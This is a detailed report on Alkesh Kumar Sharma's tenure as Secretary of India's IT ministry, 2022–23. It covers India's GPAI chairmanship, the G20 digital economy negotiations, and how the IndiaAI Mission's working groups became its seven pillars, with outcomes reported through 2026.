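# Alkesh Kumar Sharma on India's GPAI chairmanship and early IndiaAI policy

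## Sharma's career and his office at the IT ministry

Alkesh Kumar Sharma is a retired Indian civil servant who was Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for India's digital and AI policy, from May 2022 to August 2023. A Secretary is the most senior civil servant in an Indian ministry and serves under its ministers. While Sharma held the post, India was elected chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that has promoted responsible AI since 2020, and took over the G20 presidency. In the same period, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act), India's general law on personal data, and MeitY began to design IndiaAI, a programme to fill gaps in computing power, data, funding, research and skills.

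Sharma has few recorded statements on AI. Ministers made most of the public statements, and the ministry issued most of its documents without naming an author. Any account of his part in early Indian AI policy therefore has to start with his office and what it allowed him to decide.

### A career in infrastructure

Sharma belongs to the 1990 batch of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the corps of generalist administrators who fill most senior posts in the central and state governments. Each IAS officer has a home state, or "cadre", and moves between posts there and in New Delhi. Sharma's cadre is Kerala, in the far south.

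The fullest account of his career is the Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Alkesh Kumar Sharma*, a profile from his time at MeitY that reads much like a résumé and gives him generous credit. In Kerala he ran several state-owned companies, including the tourism, industrial development and electronics corporations, a minerals firm and a cement maker. He also spent more than seven years, in two periods, promoting the state's tourism under the brand "God's Own Country". From 2006 to 2009 he directed a project on urban development and poverty for the United Nations Development Programme.

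His later posts mostly involved infrastructure. As a joint secretary in the highways ministry from 2012 to 2015, he dealt with land acquisition, forest clearances and tolls, and chaired the company that introduced FASTag, the electronic tag that lets Indian drivers pay tolls without stopping. He then led the national industrial corridor corporation, which plans manufacturing zones and new industrial cities, until September 2019. Afterwards he returned to Kerala to run the Kochi metro while holding senior state government posts covering industry and large infrastructure projects.

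AI does not appear in this list. FASTag, a shared payment system for toll plazas across India, comes closest to the digital policy he would later oversee, though it is weak evidence of a philosophy of technology. His record is that of an administrator used to large projects involving many parties, and the IAS routinely moves such people into ministries whose subject is new to them.

Sharma's last posting before MeitY, at the Cabinet Secretariat, probably prepared him best for the ministry. The government made him an Additional Secretary in that office, which serves the cabinet, in March 2021, according to a copy of the order published by Taxindiaonline (2021). He rose to Secretary (Coordination) there. According to his Internet Governance Forum profile, he was in charge of cabinet proposals from the infrastructure, economic, finance, industry and agriculture ministries, so he had handled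 other ministries' requests for approval before he had to submit his own.

The Department of Personnel and Training (2022) announced Sharma's move to MeitY in an order dated 2 May 2022, which recorded the approval of the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet. He took charge on 5 May, according to Ten News's *Alkesh Kumar Sharma assumes charge as new Secretary* (2022). His predecessor, Ajay Prakash Sawhney, had held the post since June 2017. The Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney* dates the end of his term to February 2022, while Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary* gives his retirement date as 31 March. The ministry then had no full-time Secretary for some weeks, during which the telecommunications secretary, K. Rajaraman, looked after it alongside his own department.

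Sharma reached retirement age on 31 August 2023. That day, the Department of Personnel and Training (2023) named S. Krishnan, a 1989-batch officer of the Tamil Nadu cadre, to succeed him. Krishnan has been in the post since 11 September 2023, according to *S Krishnan*, a profile by the semiconductor industry's trade association, SEMI. Sharma had served a little under sixteen months, compared with more than four and a half years for Sawhney. This was a short time to start a policy and see it through, and several projects that began under him reached their final form under Krishnan.

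AI was also only one of Sharma's many responsibilities. Indian Masterminds' *IAS officer Alkesh Kumar Sharma Appointed To High-Level UN Internet Panel* highlighted his work on a 10-billion-dollar incentive scheme for semiconductor makers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named him to the panel, a group of experts on internet governance, while Sharma was Secretary. When S Krishnan replaced him, BW Businessworld's *S Krishnan Becomes MeitY Secretary* also led with semiconductors, followed by implementing the new data protection law.

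He has since returned to public office, in a role not focused on technology. The President appointed him a member of the Public Enterprises Selection Board from 17 April 2025, according to the official notice quoted in The Free Press Journal's *President Droupadi Murmu Appoints Retired IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma To PESB* (2025). The board advises the government on who should run state-owned companies, according to UNI's *Former Kerala cadre IAS officer Alkesh Sharma made member of PESB*. His three-year term will end early if he turns 65 or the government orders otherwise.

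### The Secretary and the ministers

Sharma served under two ministers at MeitY. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge, also held the railways and communications portfolios. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, ranked below Vaishnaw and also served in the skills ministry. Both were in office before Sharma arrived and were still there when he retired.

The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961* set out how a minister and a Secretary divide their work. Rule 3 puts all of a department's business under the minister in charge, who deals with it personally or by "general or special directions" to others. Rule 11 makes the Secretary the administrative head, answerable for the proper conduct of that business and for the observance of the rules. The Secretary therefore has to make sure that the minister's decisions are properly prepared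 and carried out.

The *Central Secretariat Manual of Office Procedure*, the handbook that the Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG) writes for central ministries, describes the Secretary's role in more practical terms. The 2022 edition came out in July, two months after Sharma took charge. It describes the Secretary as the minister's principal adviser "on all matters of policy and administration", with a responsibility that is "complete and undivided", and as the ministry's chief accounting authority. It reserves the shaping of overall policy for the cabinet. A minister of state such as Chandrasekhar does the work that the government specifically assigns to him.

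As "principal adviser on all matters of policy", a Secretary can shape a proposal long before any minister sees it, and papers for the minister normally pass through the Secretary first. Much of the job is also ceremonial or supervisory. In July 2022, for example, Sharma made his first visit to the headquarters of the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house technology agency, where he presided over a conference on new software for government offices. The agency's magazine, Informatics (2022), covered the visit as a special event.

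MeitY also could not act alone on the matters for which Sharma's tenure is of interest, and several ministries had helped word any policy on them by the time it became public. Rule 4 of the same rules requires a ministry to consult the law ministry on proposals for legislation, such as a data protection bill. A ministry also needs the finance ministry's agreement before it issues orders with a financial bearing, such as those funding a programme like IndiaAI, unless standing powers already cover them. On matters affecting India's external relations, which include GPAI and the G20, it must consult the Ministry of External Affairs unless that ministry has already given instructions or advice that settle the case.

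Sharma's personal views are hard to isolate mainly because his advice to Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar, where he would have argued for one course over another, went into government files. Under DARPG's manual, a file that one department refers to another is confidential, and nobody may pass it outside the central secretariat and its attached offices without the owning department's consent. India's Right to Information Act of 2005 lets the public request official information, but the manual bars officials from releasing classified information without authority. When a Secretary speaks in public, he normally presents the government's position, and his staff may well have written the text. A speech by Sharma in favour of a policy is therefore good evidence that MeitY held that policy, but weaker evidence that he thought of it or would have chosen it himself.

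However, the manual lists Secretaries, along with ministers, among the few people who may speak to the press without special authorisation. So little from Sharma on AI survives probably more because of how the ministry divided its public work than because of any rule. He ran the ministry, while Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar, as politicians, had an interest in being heard on a fashionable subject.

This report attributes a view to Sharma only if he said or wrote it under his own name. It attributes unsigned documents and press releases to MeitY, even those from his tenure, and statements by Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar only to the man who made them. It credits work that began under Sharma but was finished after 31 August 2023 to the ministry under Krishnan, and notes Sharma's part where there is evidence of it.

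### The AI policy he inherited

Sharma inherited India's first national AI plan, which came from outside MeitY. In 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for AI. According to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) for India and the World* (2025), published by the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the strategy set out how AI could serve both economic growth and social progress. It popularised the slogan "AI for All", which has outlasted several of the programmes attached to it. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office, which advises the government on science, still uses the phrase to describe its aim of making AI accessible and useful to every part of society.

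MeitY also adopted the slogan. The 2023 report by the ministry's IndiaAI working groups places "AI for All" at the "very core" of government efforts to encourage the use of AI. It links the phrase to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's motto "Sabka Saath, Sabka Vikas and Sabka Prayas", which means roughly that everyone takes part, everyone develops and everyone makes an effort. The slogan commits the government to spreading the benefits of AI widely, but it gives almost no guidance on which uses the state should restrict or who should be held responsible for harm, so officials could have supported it whether they wanted light or strict regulation.

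By the time Sharma arrived, the government had announced a national AI programme and launched a website for it. It announced the programme in the interim budget of February 2019, with a national centre as its hub, and promised the website at the same time. The website came first. Ravi Shankar Prasad, then the IT minister, launched it as the National AI Portal on 30 May 2020. MeitY had built it with Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, as a single place for news, research, training material and information on start-ups and government projects. The portal promoted Indian AI but had no power to set rules or hand out money.

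The IndiaAI working groups list four parts of the National Program on AI, which are a data management office, a national centre for AI, skilling (the usual Indian term for vocational training) in AI, and responsible AI. Under a draft data governance policy from MeitY, the data office would set the rules by which government bodies collect, process, store and give access to data, so that researchers and companies could use public datasets. The national centre was to be the programme's research hub.

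It is less clear how far the programme had got by May 2022. The working groups wrote cautiously in 2023 that MeitY "has undertaken the implementation" of it. One group was still proposing how to set up the data office, what divisions it should have and who should lead it, so at least one of the four parts was mostly a plan throughout Sharma's tenure. The same report describes IndiaAI as a complement to the National Program, meant to address "specific gaps". Its list of gaps is long, which suggests that the older programme had left a good deal undone.

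Responsible AI, the fourth part, bears most directly on safety and regulation, but it is also the vaguest. The working groups list it as a component without defining it. They come closest in the sentence before, where they write of encouraging people to adopt AI "in a responsible manner" and of building public trust in its use. On that wording, responsible AI is a way of adopting AI, in which the government wants more AI in use and wants people to have reason to trust it. The phrase does not create a legal duty or prohibit any practice.

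NITI Aayog, another government body, published a fuller definition in February 2021. Its principles for responsible AI asked that systems be safe and reliable, treat people equally, include them without discrimination, protect their privacy, be transparent and accountable, and protect and reinforce positive human values. The principles were for others to apply, and NITI Aayog had no power to enforce them. They give a fair idea of what an Indian official of the time meant by "responsible AI", though they were NITI Aayog's words and not MeitY's.

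The ministry emphasised growth. The working groups' report opens with a forecast that AI will add 967 billion dollars to the Indian economy by 2035, and it presents trust as necessary for wider adoption. Sharma inherited a popular slogan, a website and a half-built programme, but no law specific to AI.

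## India's chairs at the Global Partnership on AI and the G20, 2022–23

In late 2022, GPAI's members elected India as a future chair, and India took over the presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. Of the two, only GPAI was set up to deal with AI. Sharma's documented role was at the G20, where he chaired the officials' group on the digital economy, and that group had little to do with AI.

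### GPAI and its chairs

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations, and the partnership works on applying AI and putting existing principles into practice rather than writing high-level norms. It took those principles word for word from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that also hosted GPAI's secretariat. GPAI produces reports, datasets and software tools.

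Governments have the final say through a Council that meets in two forms. Ministers or their deputies meet once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admits new members and approves the themes for expert work. Officials meet three times a year as the Executive Council, which approves the budget and projects and appoints the experts. The experts come from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and serve as individuals for three-year terms. Together they form the Multistakeholder Expert Group, whose members do most of their work in smaller groups. In 2022 these groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, according to *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

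A Steering Committee, with six seats each for governments and experts, turns the experts' proposals into a yearly work plan for the Executive Council to approve. Contested decisions in the committee need a two-thirds majority, so neither side can win a vote alone when every seat is filled.

Three countries chair the Council together. A newly elected country spends one year as Incoming Chair, the next as Lead Chair and a third as Outgoing Chair. The Incoming Chair proposes themes for the following year's expert work. The Lead Chair runs the Council's meetings, normally hosts the annual summit and speaks publicly for the members.

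India won more than two-thirds of first-preference votes for Incoming Chair, according to MeitY figures reported in *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (Singal, 2022). A candidate needs only a simple majority to win. Canada and the United States came next and took two additional government seats on the Steering Committee.

MeitY then overstated the result. On 20 November 2022 it announced that India would take over the chair "for 2022-23" at a meeting in Tokyo the next day, according to Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23*. Several outlets repeated the claim, and some accounts of India's AI diplomacy still do. In their Tokyo declaration of 22 November, however, the ministers of GPAI (2022) welcomed India's election "as Incoming Chair for 2023" and named Japan as Lead Chair for that year. Singal's own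 article announces that India will take the chair but lists Japan as Lead Council Chair. The Indian government's later Digital India page, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, correctly lists India as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025.

GPAI's calendar probably added to the confusion. The Japanese official Yoichi Iida explained at an Internet Governance Forum session that a Lead Chair hosts the summit on the first day of its term (captions of *Open Forum #111 GPAI*, 2023). So at the Tokyo summit, Japan took over from France as Lead Chair and India became next in line. India became Lead Chair at its own summit in December 2023, more than three months after Sharma retired as Secretary.

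### What India asked for in Tokyo

Minister of State Rajeev Chandrasekhar represented India at the Tokyo summit by video link. According to ThePrint's *India calls on global AI group members to come up with framework*, he encouraged members to consider "a common framework of rules and guidelines about data governance, safety and trust". He wanted it to cover the internet as much as AI because he believed harm to users, crime and other threats to trust were spreading online.

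He also suggested that GPAI develop "common AI technologies and platforms" for all its members, agree on a shared approach to AI skills, and set up joint research through centres of excellence in member countries. He praised India Stack, India's public digital systems for identity, payments and other services, as open-source technology that had benefited millions of Indians.

Joint research and shared tools suited GPAI, which existed to run projects. The terms of reference that ministers approved at the same summit kept it from writing norms, so it was not suited to setting common rules, and the Tokyo declaration contains no framework for them. India also had no AI law of its own when it was asking for international rules.

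Sharma has no known public statements on GPAI, including on the election, the Tokyo summit or the themes India could propose as Incoming Chair. By October 2023, under his successor, India's representative on the Steering Committee was Abhishek Singh, who also ran the government's Digital India Corporation.

### Sharma's working group at the G20

Far more of Sharma's public statements come from the G20. He chaired its Digital Economy Working Group, with Sushil Pal, a joint secretary at MeitY, as co-chair. In this group, officials prepare the yearly meeting of digital economy ministers. Its three priorities under India's presidency were digital public infrastructure, security in the digital economy, and digital skilling; AI was not among them. Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services.

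The group first met in Lucknow from 13 to 15 February 2023. That week MeitY announced a partnership with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) to promote digital public infrastructure. In UNDP's *Inspiring Collective Action on Digital* (2023), Sharma argued that other countries could learn from India's identity and payment systems, and said "we want to create a global knowledge hub" for governments building their own. On the second day he told delegates that the goal was to make the benefits of technology available to everyone, according to Communications Today's *First DEWG meeting continues its momentum on second day*. He called digital public infrastructure crucial and security paramount, and presented skilling as a way to narrow inequalities and prepare workers for the future.

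Sharma's closing press briefing was mostly about publicity. He described a mobile exhibition that had visited more than 75 places and reached about 120,000 people, according to The Statesman's *India successfully organised first meeting of G20 Digital Economy Working Group*.

After the Lucknow meeting, few people thought the G20 could agree on digital public infrastructure, according to Carnegie India's *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023). In April, officials and experts still expected a short, loosely worded paragraph at best.

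Sharma's own words are hardest to find for the second meeting, held in Hyderabad from 17 to 19 April. He and the telecommunications secretary, K. Rajaraman, briefed reporters on the agenda the day before it opened, but Outlook Business' *Second Meeting Of G20 Digital Economy Working Group Begins In Hyderabad* attributes the briefing to both men jointly. The Hindu's *Spotlight on digital skilling, cyber security, DPI at G20 working group meet* mentions his address of 18 April without reporting its content. On an excursion to the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, delegates saw a test site for autonomous navigation and an AI-powered kit for RNA tests.

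Sharma was more specific in Pune, where the Digital Economy Working Group met from 12 to 14 June. At a press conference the day before the meeting, he announced that India would sign agreements with "some of the interested countries" on sharing India Stack, according to The Week's *Third meeting of DEWG under G20 to be held in Pune* (2023). The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *3rd Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG) Meeting* (2023) reported that Armenia, Sierra Leone, Suriname, and Antigua and Barbuda signed. None of the four belongs to the G20, so India was already sharing its model with smaller countries while the larger ones were still negotiating the wording.

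In his opening remarks in Pune, Sharma stressed four things that India wanted from the group, according to Punekar News (2023):

- a One Future Alliance, through which governments, companies and donors would coordinate their work on digital public infrastructure
- a global repository of such systems
- a toolkit for teaching children and young people about online safety
- a virtual centre of excellence on skills

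He also welcomed guests to a parallel summit on digital public infrastructure. In the speech excerpts in the Global DPI Summit's *Consolidated Report on Global Digital Public Infrastructure Summit* (2023), he presents such infrastructure as a tool for economic and social growth and does not mention AI. The notes under Chandrasekhar's name describe partnerships on AI and language models as useful to all the countries involved.

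After the Pune meeting, nineteen of the twenty negotiating teams began to converge, according to Carnegie India, which does not name the twentieth. The last meeting opened in Bengaluru on 16 August, about two weeks before Sharma retired. He emphasised "inclusive, decisive, ambitious, and action-oriented priority areas", in the words of the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *G20 4th Digital Economy Working Group Meeting* (2023). Sarkar Daily, a small outlet and the only known source for the remark, reported in *Bengaluru hosts the opening of the G20 Digital Economy Working Group meeting* that he also told delegates they had a 17-page text with only minor issues left to resolve.

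### What the ministers agreed

The ministers met on 19 August 2023 and adopted the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023). The main text mentions AI once, near the end, in a list of subjects that Brazil planned to take up as the next G20 president. One annex notes that automation and AI could eliminate some jobs and change others. Another, on the design of digital public infrastructure, recommends avoiding "erroneous algorithmic bias". A footnote on skills cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The ministers made no commitment on the safety or regulation of AI.

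This was largely India's choice, since the country holding the presidency proposes the agenda. AI was also on other diplomatic agendas that year. In May the G7, under Japan's presidency, had begun the Hiroshima Process to deal with generative AI.

India got its definition of digital public infrastructure, the first agreed by a multilateral grouping of this kind, according to Carnegie India. The ministers hedged it heavily, calling digital public infrastructure an "evolving concept" that countries could adapt and rename, and making the accompanying framework voluntary. They also allowed for both proprietary and open-source software, although the Indian model leans towards open source. Carnegie India argues that the framework could be useful without enforcement because countries had lacked a shared vocabulary. That seems fair for a term only about a year old, but the wording lets each government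 decide what counts as digital public infrastructure.

The ministers gave uneven support to the four items that Sharma had stressed in Pune. They welcomed the online safety toolkit and the repository, which India would build and maintain. They recognised the value of the skills centre, which UNESCO would run. They only noted "the discussion initiated by the Indian Presidency" on the One Future Alliance, the most ambitious of the four. Delegates in Pune had also discussed a One Future Fund, which the main text does not mention.

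India's plans for digital skills also shrank. In Hyderabad, India had held a workshop on a "Mutual Recognition Framework on Digital Skills", according to LatestLY's *Second meeting of G20 Digital Economy Working Group concludes in Hyderabad*. The ministers settled for a roadmap for comparing skills across countries, which does not oblige anyone to accept another country's qualifications.

The G20 members could not agree on Ukraine. Paragraph 24 records that most members strongly condemned the war, while noting "other views and different assessments of the situation and sanctions". Russia rejected the paragraph as outside the G20's mandate but accepted the rest of the text. China objected that the meeting was not the place to discuss geopolitics. India therefore issued the paragraph as a chair's summary, without unanimous agreement. This is probably why the draft "declaration" that officials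 had discussed in Bengaluru became an "outcome document and chair's statement".

A photograph in UNDP's *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* (2023) shows Sharma beside Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, at the launch of two guides to digital public infrastructure that day. Sharma had presided over the officials' negotiations throughout. It is harder to tell how much of the text he shaped himself, because dozens of bilateral meetings contributed to it, and Carnegie India credits the Indian side, the other countries' negotiators and partners such as UNDP and the World Bank.

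### GPAI under India and after

India began its year as Lead Chair with a summit in New Delhi in December 2023, by which time S. Krishnan was Secretary. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit. According to PMIndia, the prime minister's official website, he asked whether a software watermark could identify AI-generated material and suggested an audit that would sort AI tools into red, yellow and green by capability.

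*GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) reported that all 29 members adopted the New Delhi declaration the next day, after four hours of discussion. Its three themes were collaboration, governance and inclusivity. Members agreed to work together on AI applications and on training people, much as Chandrasekhar had proposed in Tokyo, and to discuss how to govern AI safely. They also wanted to bring in more countries from the global south, and Senegal gained a place on the Steering Committee. Chandrasekhar told reporters that GPAI would be at the "front and centre" of shaping AI governance. A smaller group of members was to work out principles and guardrails over the following months, before a possible mid-term meeting.

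The main result of that meeting, held in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, was a merger. Rediff Money's *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision* (2024) reports that members, chaired by Jitin Prasada, by then India's minister of state for IT, agreed to an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. It would unite all OECD and GPAI countries on an equal footing, keep the GPAI name and combine the two organisations' AI experts into one community. GPAI's official summit report puts the initial membership at 44 countries.

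The practical case for merging was strong. The OECD (2024) promised lower costs and less duplication between two bodies that worked on the same subject and shared many members. It also proposed to admit new countries only by consensus of all members. Under GPAI's 2022 terms, two-thirds of the members could settle a disputed application, so the change gave every member a veto.

The merger was hard to reconcile with what India had obtained seven months earlier, when the New Delhi declaration of 2023, according to the summit report, emphasised GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The 2022 terms had also required every GPAI publication to carry a notice that the partnership was separate from the OECD. India, which is not an OECD member, kept an equal place in the new arrangement but gave up much of that independence. Vaishnaw nonetheless presented the agreement as proof of India's leadership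 in the global debate on AI.

GPAI's Council returned to New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. MeitY hosted the meeting, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired it, according to GPAI (2026). The Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members. Its planned work included better data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, and a policy toolkit for member and non-member countries. It also included a system for companies to report on how they follow the G7's voluntary Hiroshima Process code of conduct. Of the planned items, this was the closest to the common rules that Chandrasekhar had requested in Tokyo.

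## The design of IndiaAI, 2023–24

Sharma's fullest known statement on AI dates from May 2023, when an Indian supercomputer called AIRAWAT ranked 75th in the Top500 list of the world's most powerful computers. MeitY was designing IndiaAI at the time and had little computing power of its own to build on, as AIRAWAT shows.

### Sharma's case for AI

*India's AI supercomputer 'AIRAWAT' ranked 75th in Global Supercomputing list* (Singal, 2023) quotes Sharma as saying that India had a "competitive advantage for AI" because of its "massive data availability, strong digital economy and skilled workforce". He described India's work as applied AI in fields including language processing, medical imaging, agriculture, education, robotics and "solutions for the strategic sectors". He added that India would use AI to help citizens and organisations solve the most pressing problems of society and the economy.

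The government's AI portal, IndiaAI (2023), published a slightly different version. In it, Sharma calls AI "the most promising technology in the digital age", which closely resembles a sentence Singal writes in her own voice. It also replaces "strategic sectors" with "vital industries". In Indian official usage, "strategic sectors" normally means fields such as defence, space and atomic energy. Both versions probably come from one press release, and Singal's looks closer to the original.

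Sharma bases his argument on things India already had. The three advantages he lists do not include computing power, even though he was speaking about a supercomputer. He does not mention the large language models behind the previous six months' excitement about AI, unless "language processing" covers them. He also mentions no risks, whether to jobs, to privacy or from systems that fail or discriminate. An official congratulating a government laboratory has little reason to raise them, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought about them.

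### What AIRAWAT could do

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body in Pune, built AIRAWAT with MeitY funding as part of the National Program on AI. It was a proof of concept with a capacity of 200 "AI petaflops". One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. C-DAC joined it to an older machine, PARAM Siddhi-AI, which had 210 AI petaflops, for the total of 410 that officials quoted.

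That total is a theoretical peak in mixed precision, in which much of the arithmetic uses shorter, less exact numbers that AI training tolerates well. The Top500 uses double precision, the longer and more exact numbers that scientific simulations need. By that measure the combined machine had a peak of about 13 petaflops and sustained 8.5 in testing. The 75th place was for the two machines together and was based on a figure about a fiftieth of the advertised one.

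AIRAWAT's 75th place in a ranking of general scientific computing cannot support the portal's claim that the result put India "atop the list of AI supercomputing nations worldwide". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology planned to expand AIRAWAT to 1,000 AI petaflops. By November 2024 AIRAWAT had slipped to 136th, still at 8.5 petaflops, according to the ministry's written answer to Parliament, *National Supercomputing Mission* (2024).

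### Seven working groups

MeitY divided the design of IndiaAI among seven working groups of academics, company representatives and officials. The exact date it set them up is unclear, but one group must have received its brief after the finance minister's budget speech of February 2023, because it had to plan three research centres she announced in that speech. By 23 May all seven were at work and due to report within weeks, according to exchange4media's *Committee to submit framework for AI rules in a few weeks* (2023). Despite that headline, the groups wrote very little about rules for AI.

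The groups therefore did much of their work under Sharma. No known document shows that he set their tasks, chose their members or commented on their drafts. The IndiaAI working groups' report lists other officials from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology as conveners, such as Sushil Kumar Jangid for the research centres and Naveen Kumar for computing power. Minister of State Rajeev Chandrasekhar did not mention Sharma when he told Parliament about the groups on 9 August 2023, in the ministry's *Centers of Excellence for AI* (2023), but ministers rarely name their officials in such answers.

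Chandrasekhar received the finished report on 13 October, six weeks after Sharma retired. Chandrasekhar called it a "guiding roadmap" for Indian AI, according to Singal's *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre* (2023).

The group on research "centres of excellence" wanted each centre to be a non-profit company based at a leading university, ideally with at least four partner institutions. The government would fund the centres for five years, but each would have to cover half its costs within three years and all its costs within five. That target was demanding for centres also meant to do foundational research, and it would have pushed them towards products they could sell. The group also suggested offering the centres to GPAI to support its expert groups, alongside the existing centres in Montreal and Paris.

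Two groups worked on data. One designed the India Dataset Platform, a single catalogue where researchers could find government datasets while each ministry kept control of its own. A central agency would help ministries clean and organise their data, and companies and other outside bodies could contribute too.

The other data group planned the National Data Management Office, the data office of the National Program on AI, in line with MeitY's draft National Data Governance Policy. The group proposed a chief executive, six divisions (including one for complaints and one for audits) and a data unit in every ministry. The office would "work like a regulator in several respects", yet the group wanted it to be non-statutory, meaning no act of Parliament would create it. It could have set standards and checked whether ministries met them, but would have had no legal powers of its own against a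 ministry that refused to share data.

The start-up group aimed for "the next 100 AI unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars each, and proposed public funding for early-stage firms. The skills group drew up a model curriculum from school to postgraduate study. It also recommended research fellowships and suggested requiring universities and colleges to retrain their teaching staff in AI at least every two years. The seventh group, on chips, recommended five years of financial incentives and design support for Indian companies that design AI processors.

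### The computing plan

The computing group made the most detailed proposal, for a three-tier national network of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Some would train new models, and others would run finished models for users, which is called inference.

| Tier | Centres | Training GPUs | Inference GPUs | Capacity (exaflops) | Storage (petabytes) | Power (megawatts) |
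|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 1 | 10,000 | none | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Mid-range | 4 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 20.8 | 400 | 10 |
| Edge | 12 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 19.2 | 240 | 15 |
| Total | 17 | 14,500 | 10,000 | 80 | 840 | 45 |

An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so the network would have had nearly 200 times the advertised capacity of AIRAWAT. The single large centre would train language models with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smaller centres would bring computing closer to users around the country, and their inference GPUs would together serve up to 100,000 people at once.

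The summary at the front of the same report recommends much less capacity, with 3,000 AI petaflops at five main locations, 2,500 for inference and 500 for small local systems. The total is at most 6 exaflops, less than a tenth of the full proposal. The two sets of figures probably come from different drafts, and "the working group recommended" is ambiguous unless the set is specified.

Hemant Darbari, a former head of C-DAC, chaired the group. Intel and Oracle, which sell computing equipment, each had a member, and most of the others came from start-ups and universities that stood to use the network, so few members had a reason to argue for a smaller one. The group recommended vetting AI developers to prevent data leaks and misuse, and issuing guidelines on privacy and ethics, but it gave each of these recommendations a single line.

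### From seven groups to seven pillars

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion dollars at the time). The Mission also has seven "pillars", but they do not match the seven groups. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Leveraging AI to Improve Governance and Public Services* (2024), an answer to Parliament by Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes all seven pillars.

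| Working group, 2023 | IndiaAI Mission, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Centres of excellence | No pillar; the government set them up separately |
| Dataset platform | Datasets Platform, now called AIKosh |
| National Data Management Office | No pillar |
| Start-up funding | Startup Financing |
| Skills | FutureSkills |
| Computing power | Compute, with a target of at least 10,000 GPUs |
| Chips | No pillar; left to the semiconductor programme |
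| None | Innovation Centre, for Indian AI models |
| None | Application Development Initiative |
| None | Safe and Trusted AI |

The government dealt with two of the three subjects without a pillar elsewhere. It set up centres of excellence for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, and announced a fourth, for education, in the 2025 budget, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). Chip design stayed with the semiconductor programme, which was supporting 24 design projects by mid-2026, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). The budget for that programme's second phase, given in Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026), is about twelve times that of the whole IndiaAI Mission.

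The loss of the data office is more serious. The Mission kept the platform for ministries to share datasets, but none of its pillars includes a body to set standards for that data or press ministries to provide it.

The Mission kept the computing plan but changed its form. The group had envisaged 17 purpose-built centres run with private partners. The Mission instead invites private companies to supply GPUs from their own data centres and subsidises users. This was quicker, and the government avoided owning chips that would soon be outdated, but the supply came to depend on whether companies could earn enough from providing it.

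Two of the three new pillars drew on the report. The computing group had planned for training large language models and had ranked the uses of AI it wanted to support, with government services first. The third pillar, Safe and Trusted AI, had no working group. The National Program on AI already covered responsible AI, and MeitY may have seen no need for a separate group. As a result, nobody had worked out a detailed plan for safety when the cabinet approved the Mission.

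The pillar covers technical tools, self-assessment checklists for developers, and governance guidelines. Its first eight projects went mostly to universities, and most deal with bias, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. IIT Jodhpur is studying "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, and NIT Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems. Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. One project, Track-LLM, covers risk assessment for large language models.

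The number of projects had risen to 13 by December 2025. In May 2025 the government invited institutions to join a planned IndiaAI Safety Institute. It was still setting up the institute in July 2026, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

### Results by late 2026

By October 2025 the Mission's suppliers had offered 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the original target and well above the working group's figure of 24,500. Users paid a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In 2026 the government said it was adding 20,000 more GPUs, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

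Use has lagged behind supply. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If that figure covers all subsidised use, it equals only about ten days of running 38,000 GPUs. A senior official conceded in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

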